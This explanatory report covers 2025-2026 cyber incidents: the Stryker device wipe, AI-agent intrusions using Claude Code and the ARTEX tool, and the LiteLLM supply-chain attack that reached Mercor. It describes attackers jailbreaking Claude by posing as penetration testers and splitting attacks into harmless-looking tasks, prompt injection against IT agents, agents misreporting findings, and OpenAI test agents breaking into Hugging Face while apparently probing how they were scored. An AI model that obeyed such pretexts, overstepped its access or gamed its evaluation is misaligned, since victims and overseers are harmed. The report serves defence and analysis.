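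Late shipments of personalised implants also delayed some patients' operations planned for the week of 16 March. Some hospitals temporarily kept Stryker's representatives out, and Lobo acknowledged that the company lost some urgent cases as a result.

Stryker's first-quarter sales grew 2.6% to $6 billion, after growing 10% to nearly 12% in every quarter of 2025, according to MedTech Dive. The company would not say how much it had lost in sales. Shagun Singh of RBC Capital Markets calculated that organic sales, which exclude acquisitions and currency movements, fell about $317 million short of what analysts had expected. Stryker's own growth target gives a similar estimate. The company was aiming for organic growth of 8% to 9.5% over the year and achieved 2.4% in the quarter, a shortfall of roughly $330 million to $420 million on sales of about $5.9 billion a year earlier. The attack may not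 account for all of that shortfall.

Much of this money was only delayed. Hospitals already had many of Stryker's joint implants in stock, so surgeries went ahead, but the company couldn't record all of the sales while its systems were down. Most patients whose hip or knee replacements were postponed would still have the surgery later. Sales for urgent injuries such as broken legs were more likely to be lost permanently, because those patients couldn't wait for Stryker to recover. Adjusted earnings per share fell by 8.5% to $2.60, partly because of tariffs and higher interest costs.

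In April Stryker kept its full-year forecast. By July it had narrowed its forecast for organic sales growth to between 8.3% and 9.3%, and it was still paying for IT repairs and working through a large backlog of hospital beds, MedTech Dive reported. Results were worse in the third quarter, when net earnings fell by 12.3% and management admitted missing its own targets, according to StockStory's *Why Stryker (SYK) stock is trading lower today* (2026). FN2's *Stryker Corporation earnings overview* mentions a lower forecast and a slower market for hips and knees. Stryker's optimism in April therefore looks misplaced, but the attack may have had little to do with the weaker results.

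Employees have also sued the company. In its April filing with the US financial regulator, Stryker mentioned litigation only as a risk, and it is too early to say what the lawsuits will cost.

### What Stryker had to tell investors

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The report, filed under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety.

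On the day of the attack, Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) disclosed a global disruption under Item 8.01, a heading for other events, because the company had not yet decided whether the incident was material. SEC staff had recommended this heading in 2024 for companies that want to report early. The next day Stryker's security chief, Dave Nathans, briefed customers and security specialists, and the company published an account of the meeting in a second filing. It used the heading for Regulation FD, a rule meant to stop companies from giving selected investors important news before everyone else.

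Stryker did not declare the incident material to its operations and first-quarter results until 9 April, in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026). It did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast.

Four weeks seems a long time to decide that a worldwide halt in production matters to investors. Stryker could reply that a halt in March might have made little difference to the year's sales, and that it needed time to find out. The delay probably did investors little harm, since they had known about the disruption from the first day. But disclosing early made the first filing less accurate. Stryker said in it that it had no indication of malware, and did not correct this for twelve days.

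### Limiting what one account can do

On 18 March CISA published advice on protecting device-management systems, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker. It urged companies to follow Microsoft's new guidance, *Best practices for securing Microsoft Intune*, and to apply the same principles to other vendors' products.

CISA's first recommendation was least privilege. Intune lets a company define what each administrator may do and to which devices. If Stryker's 80,000 devices had been divided equally among 20 regional administrators, a thief with one of their accounts could have reached 4,000 devices. These limits would not have restricted a Global Administrator, so a company should have very few Global Administrators. Administrators should also use a separate account for administrative work and an ordinary one for email and browsing, so that a phishing message can do less damage.

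CISA also recommended login methods that resist phishing. A physical security key, for example, won't work on a fake login page, but an employee can type a password and a code into one.

The third measure was to require a second administrator's approval before a device is erased, which Microsoft calls Multi Admin Approval. This is the most direct answer to what happened at Stryker, but it fails if an intruder can create the second administrator too. These attackers might have been able to do that, since they reportedly used a new Global Administrator account. CISA therefore advised companies to require approval for changes to administrators' roles as well as for erasures. Someone also has to be available to approve urgent requests at night, which is a burden for a small IT department.

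A cap on bulk actions, which CISA did not list, would protect a company even if attackers took over both administrators' accounts. With a limit of 50 erasures an hour, the attackers could have wiped only 150 devices in three hours, and wiping 80,000 would have taken more than two months. Few companies have a good reason to erase thousands of devices in one night. One that does, perhaps because it is closing a division, can raise the limit for that job.

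The same measures suit an AI agent that manages computers. An agent that can reset one employee's laptop may be able to reset everyone's. Someone could misuse that power by stealing the agent's access token or putting a prompt injection in a support request, or the agent could misunderstand an honest instruction. In all three cases the console receives a valid command from a valid account. The company should set the limits in the console, where the agent can't change them, and not rely on telling the agent to be careful. For example, the company might let a help-desk agent request the erasure of one device at a time, up to ten a day, but not let it create accounts. A person should approve each request, and ten a day is few enough that the person might read them all.

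## From Claude Code to ARTEX, 2025 and 2026: intrusions run largely by AI agents

In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected hackers who were using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. The hackers chose the victims, and the agent did most of the work after that. A year later several groups were doing much the same with ARTEX, a free hacking program that can direct AI agents against many organisations at once. Most of the techniques were familiar, but the agents could try them far more often than a person could.

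### The 2025 campaign

Claude Code normally writes and runs software for programmers. The hackers connected it to ordinary security-testing tools and aimed it at about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged "with high confidence" that the hackers were a group linked to the Chinese state.

Anthropic trains its models to refuse such work. The hackers got round this by telling Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm testing a client's defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The agent then mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its likely value.

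In its report that November, Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from exploring a network to breaking in. Anthropic published no calculation behind the percentage, and readers could easily mistake it for AI's share of the decisions. If a person gives five instructions and an agent runs 495 commands, the agent has done 99% of the steps, even though the person chose the target.

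Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Claude slowed the hackers down by sometimes reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks. The company closed the hackers' accounts and informed victims and the authorities.

### Doubts about Anthropic's evidence

Several outside researchers found the report unconvincing. It named no victims and gave none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could have used to search their own networks for the same intruders. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised this omission and thought existing defences would probably catch the publicly available tools the hackers had used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much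 out of models that gave everyone else refusals and nonsense. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since its report recommended AI for defence.

Anthropic gave only a partial answer. It wrote in its report that it had shared what it knew with the authorities, who may have seen evidence that the public has not. The day after publication, it corrected the report's claim of thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is a large error in a report about speed, and correcting it didn't help outsiders check the 80 to 90% figure.

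Tentler's objection looks weaker now than it did in 2025, because investigators have since recovered transcripts in which other attackers' agents did this kind of work. Beaumont's complaint still stands, because evidence from later attacks can't establish what happened in this one.

### How a person directs ARTEX

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which a company lets friendly hackers attack its systems to find weak points. A Chinese developer who publishes as Autumn-27 put it on the software-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects one, such as Claude, OpenAI's GPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek.

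In an alert of 13 November, the FBI said that attackers most often choose a cheap version of DeepSeek (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The FBI saw no sign that this model refuses when the user presents the work as penetration testing. The hackers in 2025 used nearly the same pretext on Claude.

The person in charge picks a target and states a goal in ordinary words. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, explains that a main agent then hands the work to planning agents, which decide what to try, and working agents, which carry it out. The agents keep a shared record of what they learn, so each can build on what the others have found. If one route into a network fails, they try another. The person can therefore run several intrusions at once and step in only when one needs a decision.

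The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, saying it was meant for research and authorised testing. By then many people had copies. In its alert, the FBI cited more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet in early November. One doctored copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained hidden code that let outsiders take over the computer running it, and the victims of this supply-chain attack may have included people who planned to use ARTEX against others.

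### Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributes one large ARTEX campaign to a Chinese state-linked group that the security firm calls Vapor Panda. In the 11 days from 17 October 2026, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as pharmaceuticals, semiconductors, defence and finance.

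CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a program to control the victims' computers remotely. It also saw attempts to guess passwords or find working logins at at least 12 others, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026).

Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, reports a much larger number of compromised organisations, about 140. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence, held with "moderate confidence", of a successful intrusion. The two figures can both be right if the intruders broke into many organisations but CrowdStrike could observe what they did next at only nine. But 140 is an estimate, so a company comparing itself with the victims should start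 from the nine.

The evidence is unusually detailed because the attackers were careless. Their ARTEX server sometimes exposed its files to the internet, and CrowdStrike collected transcripts of the agents' work. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) describes instructions written in Chinese, labelled as coming from a human and timestamped in China's time zone. An attacker could fake the language and the timestamps, but would have little reason to on a server that nobody was supposed to see. The clues point more clearly to a Chinese-speaking operator than to the Chinese state, and Bot Mutiny found no government or victim that had confirmed CrowdStrike's account.

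CrowdStrike also has a product to sell. It reported that the operators told their agents to look for Windows computers without its Falcon security software. That claim promotes Falcon, but it is also plausible, because intruders have good reason to avoid computers with security software.

In one of the intrusions, at a Greek government body, a person gave the agent a set of login keys from 2022. Nobody seems to have changed them since, and the agent used them to read the organisation's mail. The agent saved the intruders some work, but the four-year-old keys would have been dangerous even without AI.

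### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, which requires standing access to their accounts. In October 2026 intruders used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to try to enter those accounts. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, another Chinese state-linked group. CrowdStrike considers the group's activity separate from Vapor Panda's.

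The intruders used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, at 2,900 attempts per minute, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access to "many organizations".

Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft made the link because internet addresses published by ConnectWise matched ones from Microsoft's investigations of the group. The match is stronger evidence that the two sets of attacks are connected than that a government was behind either, because different hackers can use the same servers. China's foreign ministry had earlier denied any knowledge of ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks.

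Microsoft also counted more than 111,000 failed logins on 11 October alone. Nearly 98% of the activity was lockouts, in which an account shuts itself after too many wrong guesses. Lockouts work as well against an agent as against a person, but they don't stop an intruder who has valid credentials, which is why the stolen backup credentials mattered.

Other attackers, who wanted money, used ARTEX to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions in South Korea. A similar tool called Cairn was used in a campaign against American chip makers, defence companies and civil-society groups. Jones (2026) describes that campaign in *China-nexus actor uses AI tool in campaign targeting US defense, semiconductor industries*, based on a report by the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

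| Campaign | Targeted | Entered | Robbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 2025 | About 30 organisations | A handful | Some, with no amount published |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed, about 140 estimated | Mail read at a Greek government body; no total |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | More than 2,250 customers' systems | Unclear | Unclear |
| South Korean finance, 2026 | Several institutions | Unclear | Data on about 67,000 people |
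| Cairn, 2026 | At least 19 organisations | 10 | Some of those 10 |

All of these campaigns look much smaller judged by the right side of the table than by the left, partly because outsiders can see so little. A security firm can count login attempts from its own records, but often only the victim can tell what the intruders took, and few victims have disclosed it.

### The suspected breaches at the CIA and FBI

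CISA announced at the end of November that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving tools like ARTEX at US federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but it would not give a number (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX against several US agencies. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) says the officials cited by the Times were "quite confident" that such hackers had entered an intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. An FBI crime database was also hit, and *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) includes the Department of Agriculture among the affected agencies. AsiaOne's *China-linked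 hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) calls the CIA and FBI networks sensitive, while Inquisitr says the analysis system was unclassified, though unclassified systems can also be sensitive.

The next day, the FBI publicly warned of AI-run attacks on governments and companies. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, points out that the FBI named no agencies or suspects and announced no arrests. So the suspicion of China, as publicly reported, comes from unnamed officials.

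Most of the details about particular cases in the FBI's earlier alert of 13 November came from security firms, as YAC News notes, so the alert is weak independent confirmation of what those firms had found. For example, the alert, reproduced in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), repeats Microsoft's finding that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. Canadian cyber officials gave better support for that finding when they said they had dealt with incidents just as fast.

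### How fast the attacks are

Figures for the speed of an attack are hard to compare because the clock starts and stops at different points.

| Time | What the clock measured | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes on average | A criminal's first foothold to a second computer, during 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| 12 minutes | First access to full control, in one attack in September 2026 | The victim |
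| Under 3 hours | Choice of target to privileged access, in the faster ARTEX cases | Microsoft |
| Under 10 hours | A whole ransomware attack, including the extortion | Palo Alto Networks |
| 3 to 4 days | Installing an agent to taking over a network's administrator accounts | Kaspersky |

Criminals using ordinary scripts were already getting faster. CrowdStrike's average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, before ARTEX appeared, so the drop doesn't measure ARTEX's effect.

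The 12-minute attack hit the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), which finds security flaws and warns the owners of affected systems. DIVD's account is useful because it comes from a victim, though it describes a single case. According to Business of Tech (2026), Palo Alto Networks said the ten-hour ransomware attack would have taken a human crew about two weeks. That attacker also left the victim an eighty-page security audit.

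Kaspersky's case, at schools or universities in Africa and Latin America, shows that an attack can be slow even when it uses a fast agent. Zorz recounts that the attackers broke in by hand, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it secured its access and studied the first computer within two minutes. It then spent about five hours mapping the network. A company that had noticed the initial break-in would have had two weeks to stop the rest of the attack.

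Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that a human intruder typically types up to 40 commands an hour, and that ARTEX could exceed 1,500. If a company needs 29 minutes to react, a person can run about 19 commands in that time and an agent 725. Many of the agent's commands will achieve nothing, so it isn't 38 times as effective. But it may finish the theft before the security team responds, when a human intruder would still have been looking around.

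### Cheap attempts

The number of attempts may matter even more to businesses than the speed. In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies price text. At a hypothetical 20 cents per million tokens, this would cost $280. The agents' answers would cost extra, but the total could still be less than a skilled hacker earns in a day.

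At such prices, an attacker can afford to fail most of the time. Suppose a team used to attack ten companies a month and get into three. If agents let it attack 200 a month and get into only 5% of them, it now has ten victims. The average company is in more danger, even though the team's success rate has fallen from 30% to 5%.

The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks. Amazon found groups that used ARTEX to steal customers' keys to AI services, then spent the stolen credit on finding more keys. This is a different crime from copying the models themselves.

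The number of such attacks seems to be rising. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. Some of that increase may come from looking harder after the first ARTEX cases. Firms that help hacked companies told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, but some of the extra breaches may not have involved AI. All these firms sell protection or repairs, so they benefit when customers are afraid.

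### Whether AI changes the danger to business

An agent still needs a way in, such as the Greek body's old keys or the standing access to their accounts that ConnectWise's customers had given one supplier. Meyers has every reason to stress the threat, yet he told Kapko that only the speed and scale of the attacks are new. CISA agrees. If they are right, a company that already handles basic security well has less to fear than someone reading the headlines might think.

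This is only partly reassuring, because no large company does the basics well everywhere. It may guard its main systems closely but forget an old supplier portal or an app that one department built years ago. Such neglect used to be fairly safe, because few skilled hackers would spend a week searching for a forgotten portal at an ordinary manufacturer. According to the FBI, ARTEX is good at finding these systems. An agent can also exploit several small mistakes in sequence to gain administrator privileges.

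Agents may also be starting to find flaws that nobody knew about. DIVD reported that its attacker used two such flaws, known as zero-days, for which no fix exists yet. Amazon suspects that hackers used Cairn to discover another while breaking into Asian universities. If this becomes common, even a company that installs every update the day it is released will sometimes be open to attack.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has no products to sell, so it is a useful check on the vendors. In May 2025 it forecast that AI would make attacks more effective and more frequent by 2027. That forecast has held up well. It also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then and expected skilled people to remain involved. Vapor Panda fits this second forecast, since a person directed its agents and supplied some of the keys. The DIVD attack fits less well, because DIVD believes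 the agent acted on its own.

An attack may not need a hostile operator. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

AI has therefore changed the danger most for companies that relied on being too small or uninteresting to attack. Banks and defence contractors already faced patient, skilled intruders, but now have less time to stop them.

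### Faster patches and automatic containment

The most obvious change is to install security updates sooner. According to CrowdStrike's *Threat Hunting Report* (2026), 88% of the attacks the company saw in the first half of the year on flaws with published, working attack code came within 48 hours of the code's publication. A company that updates its systems once a month leaves a new flaw open for about 15 days on average, which is far too long for a server reachable from the internet.

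CrowdStrike's figure leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever attacks, so a company needn't treat every update as an emergency. It can prioritize internet-facing systems and flaws with public attack code, and test the other updates properly, since a bad update can stop a factory too.

The FBI's December notice also recommends that companies' systems automatically cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines at once, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Until now, many companies have had an analyst approve each step first, which makes sense against an intruder who types 40 commands an hour but may be too slow against an automated attack.

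Automatic containment will sometimes lock out legitimate users, such as an employee who logs in from an airport just before a meeting. An attacker could also set off false alarms on purpose to shut a business down. A sensible company would begin with steps that are easy to undo, such as cutting off one laptop or cancelling one access token, and have a person decide whether to disconnect a production line. The FBI also wants a person to approve payments, where a mistake is much harder to reverse.

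The notice lists 102 internet addresses and some signs of ARTEX, including the word "artex" in the labels that its software sends to servers. These will catch careless attackers. Others can change the label to something innocent-sounding like "security-scan". Cloud providers also soon give old addresses to new customers, so a company that blocks the whole list may block someone harmless. Behaviour is harder to disguise, so several new accounts within a few seconds should raise an alarm whatever label the software sends.

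The FBI also urges companies to replace permanent credentials for machines. If the keys at the Greek government body had expired after 90 days, the copy from 2022 would have stopped working long before an agent tried it.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same abilities. Early in 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them highly severe. In April Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Anthropic profits from such results, but Mozilla had to write the fixes, so it had little reason to count false alarms.

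That April Anthropic also began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software maintainers early access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own products. When Anthropic announced the project, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and more than 99% of them had not been fixed. A model can find flaws much faster than the volunteers who maintain free software can fix them.

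Defenders have some advantages. A software maker can give an AI model its full source code and let it search for flaws for months without setting off an alarm, while an attacker often has to work from outside. But each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, and customers who install it late may be worse off than before anyone found the flaw. AI that finds more flaws therefore makes slow patching more dangerous.

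Most companies buy their software and can't repair it themselves, but they can still run a testing agent on their own networks to look for forgotten portals, old keys and accounts with too much access. Controls outside the model should limit which systems the agent can access, as with an agent that manages laptops. Companies should test on a copy of the network first if they have one, and check where the tool came from, given what was hidden in that popular copy of ARTEX.

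## LiteLLM and Mercor, 2026: a tampered AI library and stolen training data

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a free library that lets one program use AI models from many companies. The tampered code stole passwords and keys from the computers that ran it. The attackers had got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software for security flaws. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, was one of the victims. In October someone tampered with LiteLLM again, by a different route.

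### Why a LiteLLM server holds so many keys

Each AI company has its own format for questions and answers and issues its own keys. LiteLLM translates between the formats, so a programmer can switch from one model to another without rewriting the program. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, reports that LiteLLM can reach more than 100 models.

A company can build the library into a single program or run it as a gateway, a server that passes requests from the whole company to its AI suppliers. The gateway keeps the company's keys to those suppliers, so employees don't need copies. It gives each user a separate key and records how much each user spends. An administrator controls all of this with a master key.

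The arrangement is sensible, but an attacker who takes over the gateway may gain access to paid accounts with several AI suppliers and to the conversations that pass through it. The same server often holds keys to databases and cloud accounts.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key, so an attacker could get into them without a supply-chain attack.

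### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free scanner maintained by the firm Aqua Security. Developers run it in their build pipeline, the automated process that tests, packages and publishes their software. A program that runs there can often read the keys used for publishing.

In late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline and stole an access token with broad privileges. StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (2026) dates the takeover to 28 February. The Trivy team noticed the attack and replaced its credentials on 1 March, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) acknowledges that the team missed some.

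On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. They also redirected nearly all the version labels of a Trivy add-on for GitHub, so pipelines set to use a version they had run for years now downloaded malicious code under the old label. The malware in the add-on ran before the real scan, so developers still saw the results they expected. Aqua contained the attack that evening, but three days later the attackers published more malicious copies of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

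LiteLLM's pipeline was not set to use a specific version of Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, write that a compromised version apparently ran there and copied LiteLLM's publishing keys. They run the company behind LiteLLM, so they might prefer an explanation that starts with someone else's mistake, but they also list three of their own. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the researcher Rami McCarthy also connected LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack.

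At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software. Version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and did not change the source code on GitHub, so a customer who checked that code would have found nothing wrong.

The same attackers altered tools from another security company, Checkmarx, including KICS, which looks for mistakes in cloud settings. Datadog Security Labs says the campaign hit Checkmarx before it reached PyPI, but the attackers may not have used Checkmarx to get into LiteLLM. Aqua Security calls the KICS compromise parallel, and LiteLLM traces its stolen keys to Trivy. The attacks still seem related, since LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists an internet address resembling Checkmarx's name among the signs of infection.

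### A bug in the malware

The malicious code searched each computer for database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and keys for logging in to other machines. It also read environment variables, which are settings where programmers often store keys to AI services. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that looked like one of LiteLLM's.

In version 1.82.7, this code was in LiteLLM's gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. The attackers presumably wanted to reach more machines, but they made a mistake. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again and so started another copy, and so on.

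Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the attack because this bug made his computer run out of memory and stop responding. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings, and the news reached programmers' forums within an hour. PyPI received 13 reports from users. If the malware had worked as its makers probably intended, it might have gone on stealing keys for days.

Sources disagree about how long the two tampered versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until PyPI blocked them, with the first user report after 79 minutes. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI runs the index and its download numbers fit. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes across all versions, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the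 two tampered versions alone.

### How many companies it reached

The number of downloads can't be used as a count of victims, because many pipelines fetch their libraries afresh each time they run. A company that rebuilds its software this way 200 times a day would have downloaded LiteLLM about 21 times while the bad versions were available. Other downloads may have gone to researchers or to machines with nothing worth stealing. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives a lower download count of just over 40,000, perhaps because it covers only one of the two versions or a shorter period.

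SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the attack exposed 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK says it reconstructed these numbers and that they need independent checking. Nvidia, Samsung and Salesforce are among the organisations potentially affected, but this doesn't mean that anyone broke into them.

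| What was counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Downloads of the two tampered versions | More than 119,000 |
| Computers that ran them | Unknown |
| Build pipelines potentially exposed | More than 430,000 |
| Organisations potentially exposed | About 2,500 |
| Confirmed victims | No full count; Mercor is one |

The pipeline figure seems inconsistent with the number of downloads. If 430,000 pipelines had each fetched a tampered version from PyPI, there would have been at least 430,000 downloads. Part of the gap may come from companies that keep one shared copy of a library for many pipelines, but CloudSEK probably also counted pipelines that could have installed LiteLLM and didn't.

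Krebs goes further than CloudSEK and writes that the attack harvested keys from more than 2,500 organisations. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged after months of software supply-chain chaos* (Otto, 2026) reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations across the attackers' whole campaign, which included LiteLLM. Unless that count is far too low, most of CloudSEK's 2,500 organisations were exposed but had nothing stolen, or have not yet discovered the theft.

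### TeamPCP

The malware in Trivy contained the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group that appeared in late 2025 and makes money by stealing data and extorting its owners. Aqua Security considered whether someone else had planted the name to mislead investigators, but found the attribution plausible because the code and the choice of targets resembled TeamPCP's earlier work.

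The group hides malware in a tool that programmers use, steals their keys, and uses those keys to tamper with the tools they publish, which lets it steal more keys. Three days after tampering with LiteLLM, the group did the same to Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services. In May someone published the source code of the group's self-spreading malware, and TeamPCP then offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with it, measured by how often people downloaded the compromised software.

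Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group told Krebs that TeamPCP is a community of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang. That makes it hard to say who did what, and arresting a few members may not stop the others. In August, Australian police arrested two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, who face 14 charges between them. No court has yet decided whether they took part. Waqas (2026), in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, puts the damage from the whole campaign at more than 500,000 exposed credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data.

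### What happened at Mercor

Mercor pays specialists such as doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade examples used to train AI models. At the end of March it confirmed a security incident and said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. Mercor's admission about its own systems is good evidence, but its claim about thousands of companies is weaker because it had no obvious way of knowing what had happened elsewhere.

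Lapsus$, a group known for stealing data and demanding money, claimed that it had taken 4 terabytes from Mercor. The group had reason to exaggerate, since it wanted to frighten the company into paying. Its figure is more than 13 times the minimum of 300 gigabytes that Waqas gives for TeamPCP's entire campaign. Both figures could be right, because 300 gigabytes is a minimum and may leave out what other criminals stole later with the same keys. But attackers tend to claim large round numbers, as Handala did when it said it had taken 50 terabytes from Stryker.

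The size of the data is a poor measure of its value. A few hundred hours of video can fill a terabyte, while the instructions for grading a model's answers might fit in an email. Those instructions could be worth far more to a competitor, because they show what an AI developer wants its next model to do well and how it judges success.

It is unclear how Lapsus$ got in if TeamPCP stole the keys. The two may have worked together, or one may have sold the other access. TeamPCP has said that it buys useful access from the contestants in its competition, so it would not be surprising if it sold access too. The access that the stolen keys gave matters more than the keys themselves, because a machine that runs LiteLLM needs keys to AI models but rarely needs one to a company's whole archive.

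Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. This was a sensible precaution, because Meta could not tell from outside whether Mercor's systems were safe again, but it seriously hurt Mercor, which depends on a few large customers. People who had worked for Mercor sued it, alleging that it had failed to protect their personal information. The claim that the intruders took 4 terabytes of data is unconfirmed, but the lawsuits may eventually show what they took and how they moved through the company.

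### Stolen data and altered data

The Mercor breach, as publicly described, was a theft. Copying training data does not alter the original, so a model trained on it will behave as it would have without the theft. The harm is that the owner loses secrets, the people named in the files lose privacy, and a competitor may save development work.

Altering the data, known as data poisoning, could change how a customer's model behaves. Nobody has publicly shown that the intruders altered anything at Mercor, but this doesn't prove that they left the data alone. Some keys that let a thief read files also let the thief change them, and an attacker who makes small changes has reason to keep quiet about them. Lapsus$ had little to gain from secret changes, though, because an extortion group wants its victim to know what it has done.

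A customer can check part of this without relying on Mercor. If an AI developer received 50,000 graded answers in February and kept a copy, it can compare the copy's hash with the hash of the same files at Mercor today. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, so matching hashes mean the files are unchanged. This doesn't work for data that arrived after the break-in, because there is no clean copy to compare it with. For that data, the customer has to inspect the answers or have other specialists regrade a sample.

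### The second attack, in October

LiteLLM resumed releases on 30 March with a rebuilt pipeline. It had put the scanner and the publishing step in separate environments, hired Google's Mandiant to investigate, and begun signing its releases. Despite these measures, its pipeline published a malicious version on 21 October.

Wang (2026) explains how this happened in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM put a settings file on GitHub that contained the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Colleagues quickly spotted the file, removed it and noted that the exposed keys had to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled the master key.

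More than four months later, on 10 October, an unidentified attacker used it to enter the platform. The platform had a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose changes to code. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited its permissions, so an experimental tool that only needed to propose changes could have made any change itself.

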